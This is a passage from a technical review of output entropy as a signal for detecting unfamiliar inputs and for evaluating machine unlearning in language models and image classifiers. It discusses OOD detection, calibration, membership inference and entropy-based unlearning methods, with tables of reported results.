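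The study tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations, and GPT-4.1-nano judged whether each answer was correct. Token entropies differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 72 combinations, but the differences were small. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the label-free version ranged from 0.568 on questions from Google searches to 0.792 on arithmetic problems. Ordinary mean entropy scored 0.574 and 0.781 on the same two datasets, so the refinement made little difference there. The same 500 answers were used as both reference and test data, which may slightly inflate the method's scores.

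None of the 80 combinations compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. For Llama 3 8B, the score worked best on the arithmetic problems, which least resemble a test of missing facts. These results support using entropy to decide which answers to check, but they provide little evidence about whether entropy can reveal what was in the training data.

### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

Entropy also misses unfamiliar inputs on which a model is confident. Fine-tuning can teach a model a confident default for questions it can't answer, and no score based on the spread of outputs can detect this. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not errors the model repeats consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

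Combining scores doesn't solve the problem either. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token entropy with semantic entropy because each detects some errors that the other misses, but errors that a model makes consistently and confidently are still hard to identify. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) has a small example of both failures. Several models had flat outputs when judging whether "Students who study more tend to get better grades" is a causal claim, which is reasonable to be unsure about. But a 3-billion-parameter model had low entropy when it misinterpreted the word "bug" in a passage about software.

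*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews systems that assign every pixel of a road scene to a known class. These systems often confidently mislabel objects such as lost cargo, which is particularly dangerous in driving. The review measures detection by average precision, which is stricter than AUROC when few pixels are OOD. With one image model, softmax entropy scored 42.7% and 36.9% on two sets of road obstacles. After the model was trained on unrelated objects to raise its entropy on unknown ones, entropy scored 81.5% and 85.4%.

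### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these failures have no simple fix. Entropy measures how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so if an aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with very high confidence.

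Li and colleagues give evidence of both kinds of error. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers are more uncertain about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution. The AUROC for telling them apart from images of unknown classes was only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also tested 14 classifiers with thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet images. Using scores based on logits, including entropy, the classifiers accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

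They found the same problem in the language model BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, another dataset. This case is less convincing, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so many of the confident answers could be correct. Li and colleagues themselves argue that it is often better for a model to handle such a shift well than to flag it.

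They think measuring epistemic uncertainty isn't a complete solution because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, keeping a range of plausible weights for its last layer. With more training images, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse. Unlimited images of the three classes would remove all uncertainty about the weights, but cats would still be a new class.

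Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, propose modelling the inputs explicitly. They add a third kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty, about whether an input is plausible given the training data, and combine it with the prediction:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

If a classifier gives 0.99 to its top class for two images, its output entropy can be the same for both. But if p(x) is a thousand times lower for the second image, the joint probability of the image and its top class is also a thousand times lower.

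One study tested an ensemble of five networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. House numbers made up a larger share of the high-entropy images than of the mixture, but many high-entropy images were from CIFAR-10. Mutual information is the term meant to measure ignorance, yet it was worse than average member entropy at deciding which images to reject. With five networks, it also can't exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, however strange the input. Adding the true input density p(x) to the top-class probability made rejection much more accurate. No deployed system knows that density, so the test shows how useful perfect knowledge of p(x) would be, not how well an estimate would work.

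Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that estimating p(x) is very hard for images and text. Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that even an exact p(x) can be the wrong score. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives −2 and 2 the same score, though −2 is far more likely to be familiar. This method has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for flagging the largest values. The best score depends on what the OOD inputs are like, which developers usually don't know in advance.

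Language models already estimate the probability of their input text, and the results of using those estimates to detect unfamiliar inputs support this objection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, raw likelihood often worked badly until they compared it with the likelihood under the base model, which served as a rough model of other text.

### Where ambiguity is low

Mukhoti and colleagues defend the use of entropy when one of the two terms in the ensemble formula is known to be close to zero, because the total is then a good measure of the other. Most images in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have one clear label, so high entropy there usually comes from unfamiliarity. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax entropy detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, not far below the 0.979 for feature density.

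Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, explain that high aleatoric uncertainty can be evidence that an image is unlike the training data, because curation tends to exclude images that annotators would label inconsistently. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if S annotators independently choose the same label. If each chooses class y with probability p_y, the image is included with probability Σ_y p_y^S. With ten annotators, a clear image of a cat (0.98 cat, 0.02 dog) has an 82% chance of inclusion. A photograph of a radio, for which annotators can only guess between cat and dog, has a 0.2% chance.

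This covers only inputs without a proper label. A digit in an unfamiliar style of handwriting still has a correct label, so annotators would agree on it. A network also has to learn to be uncertain where annotators would disagree, but the rejected images aren't in its training data. Wang and Aitchison's small test classifier was certain almost everywhere except near the boundary between its two classes, until they also trained it on outliers.

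Text from the internet hasn't been curated in a comparable way, but researchers can choose questions with one valid answer or estimate how ambiguous each question is. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes the second approach, using predicted ambiguity to decide how to interpret each question's uncertainty score. This improved error detection, and predicted ambiguity often worked at least as well as the true labels. The same adjustment could make entropy a better test of familiarity, provided that the ambiguity predictor doesn't misclassify unfamiliar questions as ambiguous.

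## Comparing entropy on forget, seen and unseen data

A question is equally ambiguous whichever model answers it, so comparing two models on the same question removes much of the effect of ambiguity. Unlearning studies have at least two versions of a model, one from before unlearning and one from after, so researchers can measure each version's entropy on the forget set, the seen data and the unseen data. But entropy also depends on the topic and format of the questions, which tokens are measured and who wrote the text, and differences in any of these can be mistaken for forgetting.

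### Three sets and three models

The full comparison measures all three sets on the original model, the unlearned model and, where possible, a model retrained without the forget set. Here are invented mean entropies, in nats, with three possible results of unlearning:

| Model | Forget set | Seen data | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Retrained | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
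| Unlearned, method A | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearned, method B | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Unlearned, method C | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Perfect unlearning would reproduce the retrained model's row, and method A comes close. Method B gives the same entropy on the forget set, but it raises entropy by more than 1 nat on every set, so general damage to the model explains most of the change. Method C raises entropy on the forget set far above that of facts the model never saw, but hardly changes it on the other two sets.

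Measuring only the forget set wouldn't distinguish A from B. The comparison also needs the original model's entropy on the forget set. If that entropy was already 1.6 nats because the model never learned those facts well, method A would have changed almost nothing. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that evaluations often assume the model knew every fact in the forget set, although it may know rare ones only partially even after fine-tuning.

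*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that models retrained on TOFU with different random seeds also differ slightly in the likelihood they give to the same answers. Retraining two or three times therefore shows how much difference to expect by chance. When retraining takes too much compute, as it usually does for facts learned in pretraining, the choice of unseen set matters more.

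### Matching the unseen set to the forget set

A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the unseen set, so it should be about equally accurate on both if they are well matched. Three studies of image classifiers report enough to check this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, removed randomly chosen training images. Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024), in *FedQUIT*, studied federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without pooling their data, and removed one user's contribution. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, removed a whole class. The table lists the accuracy of the retrained models:

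| Study | Forget set | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Random half of CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Mora and colleagues | One of ten users, CIFAR-100, classes spread evenly | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Mora and colleagues | One of ten users, CIFAR-100, classes spread unevenly | 33.5% | 51.0% |
| Mora and colleagues | One of ten users, bird photographs, classes spread unevenly | 34.4% | 56.5% |
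| Chen and colleagues | One class of CIFAR-10 | 0% | 85.7% (other nine classes) |

Ordinary test images are a good match for a random forget set, but not for the data of a user who holds most of the examples of certain classes. Retraining without that user leaves few examples of those classes to learn from, so the retrained model's entropy is probably much higher on the forget set than on the test set. An evaluator who expected equal entropy on both sets would conclude that even the retrained model had failed. Test images with the same mix of classes as the forget set would make a fairer comparison.

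Format matters in text for a similar reason. Suppose the answers in the forget set are people's names and those in the unseen set are years. A model that has not learned any of these answers might spread its probability over hundreds of first names but only a few tokens that can begin a year, so the names would have higher entropy even though both sets were equally unfamiliar. One way to check for this is to measure entropy on both sets using a model trained on neither. For TOFU, this is the model before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, and any difference in its entropy between the two sets must come from the questions themselves.

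### Which tokens to measure

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of tokens matters, using 300 questions about Stephen King and an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning. Entropy rose by 0.405 nats at tokens that carry the fact and by 0.093 nats elsewhere. The questions come from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning knowledge about real people, where fact-carrying tokens make up 9.3% of the original model's responses to forget-set questions. At that share, the average rise over a whole response would be

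0.093 × 0.405 + 0.907 × 0.093 = 0.12 nats

This is less than a third of the rise at the tokens that matter. Averaging over all the answer's tokens can also dilute the effect, because the change was concentrated on the first token. Once the text contains "Stephen", the model can still easily predict "King".

The average entropy over all tokens can also change because the mix of tokens changes, even if the entropy of each kind of token stays the same. After the model was trained to refuse forget-set questions, the share of fact-carrying tokens in its responses fell from 9.3% to 4.4%. If these tokens had an average entropy of 1.4 nats and all others 0.3, this shift alone would lower the overall average from 0.40 to 0.35 nats.

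Measuring entropy on only the answer tokens avoids both problems, but requires finding those tokens first. Xu and colleagues used a program that recognises names, then corrected its output with further processing. Such a program works well for birthplaces and book titles, but would probably miss an answer such as "because he disliked the ending".

### Given text and generated text

Entropy also depends on whether the researchers or the model wrote the text before the measured token. Researchers can give every model the same words, such as "Stephen King was born in", and compare the entropy of the next prediction at the same position. However, an unlearned model that would now refuse the question might never write those words, so its entropy there may be a poor guide to what users would see.

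When entropy is measured on generated text, each model writes its own response, so the measurement reflects normal use but doesn't compare the models on the same words. A refusal can make a forgotten fact look well known. For example, a model that is nearly certain of every word in "I have no information about that" might have an average entropy of 0.05 nats, compared with 0.15 for a correct answer before unlearning.

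Gibberish has the opposite effect. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* describes models unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the forget set's answers. These models generated unrelated gibberish and assigned it low likelihood, so their entropy was probably high. The retrained model assigned this text an even lower likelihood. Unlearned models also assigned much lower probability to the retrained model's answers than other retrained models did. High entropy in these models is therefore not evidence that they behave as if they had never seen the data.

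Measuring entropy on given text is better for testing whether a particular fact still has an effect, as long as researchers also read some generated responses to check for refusals and gibberish.

### Comparing whole distributions

Suppose a retrained model has an entropy of about 2 nats on each of 100 forgotten facts, while an unlearned model has 0.1 nats on half of them and 3.9 on the other half. Both models have a mean entropy of about 2 nats, but the unlearned model may still have retained 50 of the facts, and its entropy on the other 50 is far too high. A histogram of the entropies would show the difference.

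A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test formally compares the two models' entropy distributions. For every entropy value, it computes the share of facts at or below that value in each model, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. TOFU's standard score, forget quality, is also a p-value for the difference between the unlearned and retrained models. *CALIBURN* (2026) explains that a value above 0.05 counts as effective unlearning.

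Passing such a test is weak evidence when the forget set is small. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, according to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), so its 1% forget split covers two authors and 40 questions. With 40 values from each model, the largest difference must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level, so a method could leave a quarter of the facts untouched and still pass. With 400 values from each model, the threshold is about 0.10.

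Even identical distributions of entropy don't show which classes got the probability. A model that gives 0.40 to a wrong class and 0.35 to the forgotten one has the same entropy as a model with these two probabilities swapped. To check this, Shi and colleagues listed every class with a probability above a threshold for each image. They set the threshold so that the list would contain the right class for 95% of unseen images. After they unlearned half of CIFAR-10 by random relabelling, 68% of the misclassified forget images still had the right class on their list.

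They call this "fake forgetting", but the figure was 57% for the retrained model, which had never seen the images, so most of the 68% probably comes from general knowledge of what cats or trucks look like. Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one is again more informative than looking at the unlearned model's result alone.

### Entropy in unlearned image classifiers

Chen and colleagues plotted the distribution of entropy for a CIFAR-10 classifier before and after unlearning one of its ten classes. The original model had lower entropy on training images, including the forget set, than on test images. A model retrained without the class had clearly higher entropy on the forget set. Their two methods, which move the forgotten images towards other classes, produced distributions fairly close to the retrained model's.

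Random relabelling, which fine-tunes the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels, raised entropy on those images well above the retrained model's. The relabelled model classified 10.4% of the forget set correctly, about what uniform guessing among ten classes would achieve. The retrained model usually assigned images from the missing class to particular similar classes. For example, if a model has never seen a cat and splits its probability evenly between dog and deer, its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess among all ten classes.

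These results support the flattening claim for unseen images, but the rise in entropy after retraining has two causes. The retrained model has not seen the forget images, and it has not seen any other images of their class. Comparing the forget images with held-out images of the same class would show how much each cause contributes. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for these held-out images, but not entropy.

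Mora and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing one user's images from CIFAR-100, which need not remove any whole class. In a small vision transformer, entropy on the forget set was low before unlearning and higher after retraining, and their method, FedQUIT, closely matched the retrained model. On test images, the entropy distributions for the original, retrained and unlearned models largely overlapped, so the increase was mostly confined to the forget set. This is better evidence than a rise on the forget set alone, but the user's uneven mix of classes means the forget and test images are not directly comparable.

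The result also depends on when forgetting is measured. FedQUIT follows its unlearning step with a recovery phase, in which the remaining users continue training. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forget set was 8% just after the unlearning step and 35% after recovery, compared with 34% for the retrained model. Measuring before recovery would have suggested severe over-forgetting.

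### The Streisand effect and membership inference

Raising entropy too far can expose the data that unlearning is supposed to hide. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. With method C in the first table, forgotten facts have a mean entropy of 4.5 nats, compared with 1.8 for similar facts the model never saw. Anyone able to query the model could find the facts someone had asked to remove by looking for unusually high entropy.

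A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. The simplest entropy-based version classifies low-entropy examples as members. Other versions use the probability or loss of the correct label. The two kinds disagree when a model is confident and wrong. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, the low entropy suggests that the example is a member, but the high loss suggests that it isn't.

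An unlearned model should get the same attack score as a retrained one, which isn't necessarily the lowest possible score. Shi and colleagues report these scores for CIFAR-10, where a higher score suggests more remaining influence from the forget set:

| Model | 10% of images forgotten | 50% of images forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the retained images | 92.0% | 92.9% |
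| Randomly relabelled | 74.2% | 61.2% |

Fine-tuning on the retained images leaves the score too high. Random relabelling makes it much too low, so the forgotten images look less like training data than images the model has never seen do. An evaluator who treated a lower score as better would rank random relabelling above retraining.

In an even more extreme case, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell to zero after Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights. They interpret this as a severe Streisand effect. Random relabelling left the rate fairly low on CIFAR-10 but high on photographs of celebrities' faces, so the same method can remove too much on one dataset and too little on another.

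Attacks that use the correct label can detect traces of training in image classifiers. In *FedQUIT*'s CIFAR-100 experiment with evenly spread classes, retraining lowered a confidence-based attack's score on the forget set from 78.2% to 55.6%, and a loss-based attack's score from 71.4% to 48.8%.

The same study has only indirect evidence for text. It trained a small network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, then retrained it without one user's passages. The original model correctly predicted 66.4% of the characters in those passages, and the retrained model 58.6%. Accuracy on test passages hardly changed (57.9% against 57.4%). Training on a passage therefore made it more predictable, but the study reports neither entropy nor attack scores for this network.

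The trace is probably weaker in large language models, which are pretrained on much of their text only once or a few times. Output entropy may be about the same on a news article from the training data as on an unseen article from the same week. The difference could be larger for an unseen article from two years later, but that might reflect new names and events rather than membership in the training data.

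### Real facts and invented facts

For facts that a language model learned in pretraining, the most direct measurement comes from Xu and colleagues. They took 50 real facts from RWKU and had GPT-5.5 write 50 invented ones in the same format. They then measured the original model's predictive distribution at the tokens that carry each fact. The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from their means and spreads:

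| Score | Real facts | Invented facts | Separation score | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total probability of top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 (nats) | 0.79 | 2.47 | 1.63 | 0.96 |
| Top probability | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.94 |

The mean entropy is equivalent to an even choice among about 4 tokens for real facts and 52 for invented ones. The separation score is the mean difference between real and invented facts divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Rényi entropy with α = 2 gives less weight to unlikely tokens than ordinary entropy does. Xu and colleagues conclude that entropy separates the two groups best, although the total probability of the top five tokens has the same separation score.

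The AUROC estimate for entropy works as follows:

1. The reported spreads, as a fraction of the mean, are 0.63 for real facts and 0.21 for invented ones. The standard deviations are therefore about 0.89 and 0.83 nats.
2. If both groups follow normal distributions, the difference between a random invented fact and a random real one has a mean of 3.96 − 1.42 = 2.54 nats and a standard deviation of √(0.89² + 0.83²) = 1.22.
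3. The difference is positive unless it falls more than 2.54/1.22 = 2.08 standard deviations below its mean. The chance that it is positive is 0.98.

This is far better than most detection results for text, but the normal approximation is doubtful. Entropy can't be negative, and its standard deviation for real facts is more than half its mean, so a few poorly known facts may have much higher entropy than the rest. Those facts are the most likely to overlap in entropy with invented ones.

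The comparison is also easy because the real facts concern well-known people such as Stephen King and Confucius. Obscure facts that appeared only once or twice in pretraining would be harder to distinguish from invented ones. If the obscure facts had a mean entropy of 2.9 nats and the spreads stayed the same, the estimated AUROC would drop to 0.81. Differences in style between the benchmark's questions and those written by GPT-5.5 could also account for some of the separation.

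Xu and colleagues use a model's entropy on invented facts as a guide to how it should behave after forgetting. This is reasonable when there is no retrained model to compare against, but it may set the target entropy too high. A model that had never seen King's birthplace could still have read that he is American and sets many of his stories in Maine. It would then have fewer plausible answers than for an invented person.

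The experiment strongly supports the flattening claim and, on easy examples, the detection claim. It doesn't test the calibration claim, because Xu and colleagues neither checked whether the model was calibrated nor compared it with a better-calibrated one.

### Calibration after unlearning

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured calibration before and after unlearning. They turned TOFU's questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. These are their results for the 1% forget split:

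| Model | Accuracy, forget | ECE, forget | Accuracy, retain | ECE, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on TOFU | 27.5% | 0.435 | 26.3% | 0.519 |
| Fine-tuned on all authors | 67.5% | 0.174 | 68.3% | 0.040 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 55.0% | 0.212 | 66.3% | 0.047 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0% | 0.266 | 57.9% | 0.032 |
| Gradient difference | 42.5% | 0.239 | 59.1% | 0.026 |
| NPO | 40.0% | 0.245 | 58.2% | 0.029 |

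Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and gradient difference also trains it to do well on the retain set. On the retain set, ECE was about 0.04 after fine-tuning and slightly lower after unlearning. ECE was much higher on the forget set for every model trained on TOFU, including the retrained one.

Part of that gap comes from the small number of questions. With 40 questions spread evenly over eight confidence bins, each bin has five, so a bin's accuracy can differ widely from its confidence by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.15. The values of 0.24 to 0.27 after unlearning suggest some miscalibration, but they are not precise enough to rank the methods.

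Confidence on the retain set can also change while ECE stays low. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was at least 0.643 after fine-tuning and at most 0.617 after any of the three unlearning methods. The models therefore became less confident on data they were supposed to retain, but they stayed calibrated because their accuracy also fell.

The first row of the table suggests that outputs are not always flat on unseen data. Before training on TOFU, the model had never seen these invented authors, and its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on the retain set was 0.263 + 0.519 = 0.78, so its mean entropy over the four options was at most 0.77 nats, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess. This fits the calibration claim in one respect, since a badly calibrated model had peaked outputs on facts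 it could not know.

The retrained model's 55% accuracy on authors it had never seen is also well above chance. Training on the other authors may have taught it which kinds of answer tend to be right. Shukla and Modi looked for such shortcuts by checking whether any of the ten words that most influenced a prediction was strongly associated with one answer letter across the dataset. This was true of 85% of the fine-tuned model's predictions on the retain set. They report that unlearning increased reliance on shortcuts, but the figure on the retain set was only 85% to 87.5% for the three methods in the table.

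The retrained model can often guess the answers to these questions, so perfect unlearning should not produce uniform outputs on them. If the retrained model were calibrated at 55% accuracy, its mean entropy would be at most 1.18 nats. Pushing entropy up to 1.39 nats, the value for uniform outputs, would make the forgotten authors stand out.

Some researchers correct a model's calibration before using entropy to decide what it still knows. Wei and colleagues ask a model whether a statement is true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and apply temperature scaling to the three probabilities. They count the statement as known if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy is at most 0.69 nats. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also applies temperature scaling before computing entropy. With a fitted temperature of 1.6, ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters), but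 it hardly changed for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), going from 0.077 to 0.075.

The temperature correction can change whether a fact counts as known. If a model gives the three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.39 nats and the statement counts as known. At a temperature of 1.6, the probabilities become 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09, the entropy rises to 0.72 nats, and the statement counts as unknown. If researchers fitted a higher temperature to the unlearned model than to the original, some facts would appear forgotten even if the two models had identical logits. Reporting entropy with and without the correction would show how many of the apparent changes come from the temperature alone.

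## Unlearning methods that raise, lower or match entropy

Some unlearning methods train a model's entropy directly, so they also test how entropy relates to forgetting. If high entropy and forgetting always went together, raising entropy on the forget set should make a model resemble one that never saw the data, and lowering it should do the opposite. Several methods raise entropy towards its maximum, one lowers it towards zero, and one tries to match a model's outputs on held-out data.

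### Raising entropy

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the answers in the forget set. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, point out that this needn't raise entropy, because the lost probability can move to a single other token, such as a synonym. If training acted directly on the logits, a small gradient-ascent step of size η would lower the target token's logit by η(1 − p_target) and raise the logit of each other token k by η p_k, so the most likely alternative would gain the most. Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and end with 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. The model now rarely gives the original answer, but its entropy has fallen from 0.39 to 0.22 nats.

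Entropy maximisation avoids this by setting a target for the whole distribution. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, minimise the KL divergence from a uniform distribution u, which gives each of K tokens a probability of 1/K:

D(p‖u) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / (1/K)) = Σ_k p_k log p_k + log K Σ_k p_k = log K − H(p)

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. Since log K is constant, minimising this divergence maximises entropy. The loss averages the divergence over all tokens in the question and answer, and a second term trains the model on the retain set as usual.

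Yuan and colleagues chose this target because nobody can predict how a retrained language model would respond to the forget set, and they doubt that its behaviour is always desirable. They had a retrained model answer questions about TOFU authors it had never seen, and GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations. They instead aim to match a randomly initialised model, which they describe as guessing uniformly. Such a model lacks knowledge of English as well as of the forgotten facts.

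In their most realistic test, Yuan and colleagues made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people it could answer questions about accurately, and measured utility on questions about 20 others. The forgetting score is one minus the average of five measures, including word overlap with the reference answer and the probability of that answer.

| Method | Forgetting score | Utility | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
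| Original model | 0.304 | 0.615 | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.897 | 0.244 | 7.4% |
| NPO | 0.676 | 0.214 | 0.0% |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.931 | 0.490 | 48.5% |
| Trained refusals | 0.824 | 0.531 | 33.6% |

The first three methods also train on retained data. The last one teaches the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people, with an added loss that discourages refusals elsewhere. Refusals are usually peaked, so this model should have much lower entropy on the forget set than the one trained for maximum entropy. Yet both score well on forgetting and keep most of their utility. A model can evidently stop revealing facts with either flat or peaked outputs. (The study's own "token entropy" score measures something else, namely how varied the words in a response are.)

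Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, flatten the logits without computing entropy. For each token of a forget-set answer, their loss is

(max_k z_k − mean_k z_k)²

The flattening loss is zero only if all logits are equal, which makes the output uniform. PDU minimises this loss while trying to keep the loss on retained data below a chosen limit. It uses the flattening loss instead of entropy because the gradient of entropy becomes tiny near the maximum. If one logit is 1 and the other 127,999 are 0, the gradient with respect to the high logit is about 0.00002 for entropy and 2 for the flattening loss. The paper also proves that a small gap between the highest and average logits limits the top probability. With 128,000 tokens, a gap of 5 limits it to about 0.1%.

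After PDU removed 10% of the TOFU dataset from Llama 3.1 8B, the model had a forget success score of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for a retrained model. Its utility was also higher, but a language model judge rated its fluency at 7.7 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for the retrained model. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to incoherent responses on the forget set.

Zhai and colleagues flatten only part of the distribution, at only a few positions. Their method, PALU, works as follows:

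1. A language model marks the spans of each answer that contain sensitive information.
2. At the first three tokens of each span, the loss pulls the 5,000 highest logits of the original model towards a common value.
3. At tokens outside these spans, a KL penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones.
4. The remaining sensitive tokens have no loss of their own, because a model that no longer starts a name correctly is unlikely to finish it.

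Flattening more than 5,000 logits or more than three tokens brought almost no further benefit. Flattening only the top logit made the model nearly useless. Setting the flattened logits to the average of all the model's current logits worked better than using a uniform target, which Zhai and colleagues found too strict. A target that flattens 5,000 logits is still very flat, because an even choice among 5,000 tokens has an entropy of 8.5 nats.

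BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, sets an explicit stopping point. Its loss at each token is

max(0, τ log K − H(p)), with τ = 0.7

The cap makes the gradient zero once entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, or 8.2 nats for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Without it, training keeps changing predictions that are already very uncertain, which can damage knowledge the model should keep. In a test on Harry Potter text, removing the cap lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.658 to 0.604 and made forgetting slightly worse. This comparison used a single random seed, so the benefit of the cap is plausible but not precisely measured.

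### Lowering entropy

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that most evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, while deployed models usually sample. An answer with a probability of 0.05 never appears under greedy decoding if another answer is more likely, but a user who asks 50 times will probably see it. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding revealed none of the answers. With sampling, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

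Their remedy is to make responses to forget-set questions less varied:

L = L_NPO + λ_f H_forget + λ_r H_retain

Here H_forget and H_retain are the average token entropies on the two sets. The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers entropy on the forget set. The weight λ_r is slightly negative to keep responses to other questions varied. The method also sets the sampling temperature to zero whenever the model's average top-token probability over a response exceeds a threshold.

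On TOFU, with the small model Phi-1.5, confidence rose considerably on the forget set and stayed about the same on the retain set. As λ_f increased, the variation between sampled responses to forget-set questions approached zero. Scholten and colleagues count this as better unlearning, but a detector that uses low entropy as a sign of familiarity would rate the forget set as more familiar than before.

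The entropy term does not depend on which answer is correct. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, lowering entropy alone pushes the right answer's probability towards 1. The method therefore depends on NPO to make another response more likely first.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, later tested the entropy loss with a measure designed for repeated sampling. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing response among k samples:

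leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

If each response either leaks the answer or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for that question. A 1% leak rate per response gives a 72% chance of at least one leak in 128 samples. The study used Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, drew 200 responses per question at temperature 1, and used another model to judge whether each response entailed the correct answer.

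| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy minimisation | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Adding entropy minimisation to NPO made leakage slightly worse for every number of samples. The score tripled with more samples, which suggests that the model's responses had not become nearly identical. The entropy loss may have been too weak in this setup. It may also have lowered entropy on the original wording of the answers but not on the text the model generates. The result is evidence against this loss as a reliable fix, but not against the full method of Scholten and colleagues, which also sets the temperature to zero for confident responses.

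The retrained model scored 0.622 without being trained on the forget set, so lucky guesses are common, and a high leak@k score alone doesn't show that a model has retained anything from that set. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, repeatedly samples from the model and adds the leaking responses to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is excellent for preventing disclosure but far below the retrained model's.

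### Matching outputs on held-out data

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that making a model worse on the forget set isn't the same as making it behave as if it had never seen those examples. Their method, ReGUn, is for image classifiers. At each training step, it does the following:

1. It takes a batch of forget images and draws a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class.
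2. It runs the original model on the held-out images and averages the predictions into one distribution, q.
3. It trains the current model to bring its prediction for every forget image closer to q, by minimising D(q‖p).
4. It also trains on retained images with their correct labels.

The original model is used in place of a retrained one. It has seen the forget set but not the held-out images. When the forget set was a random sample, the two models produced similar targets.

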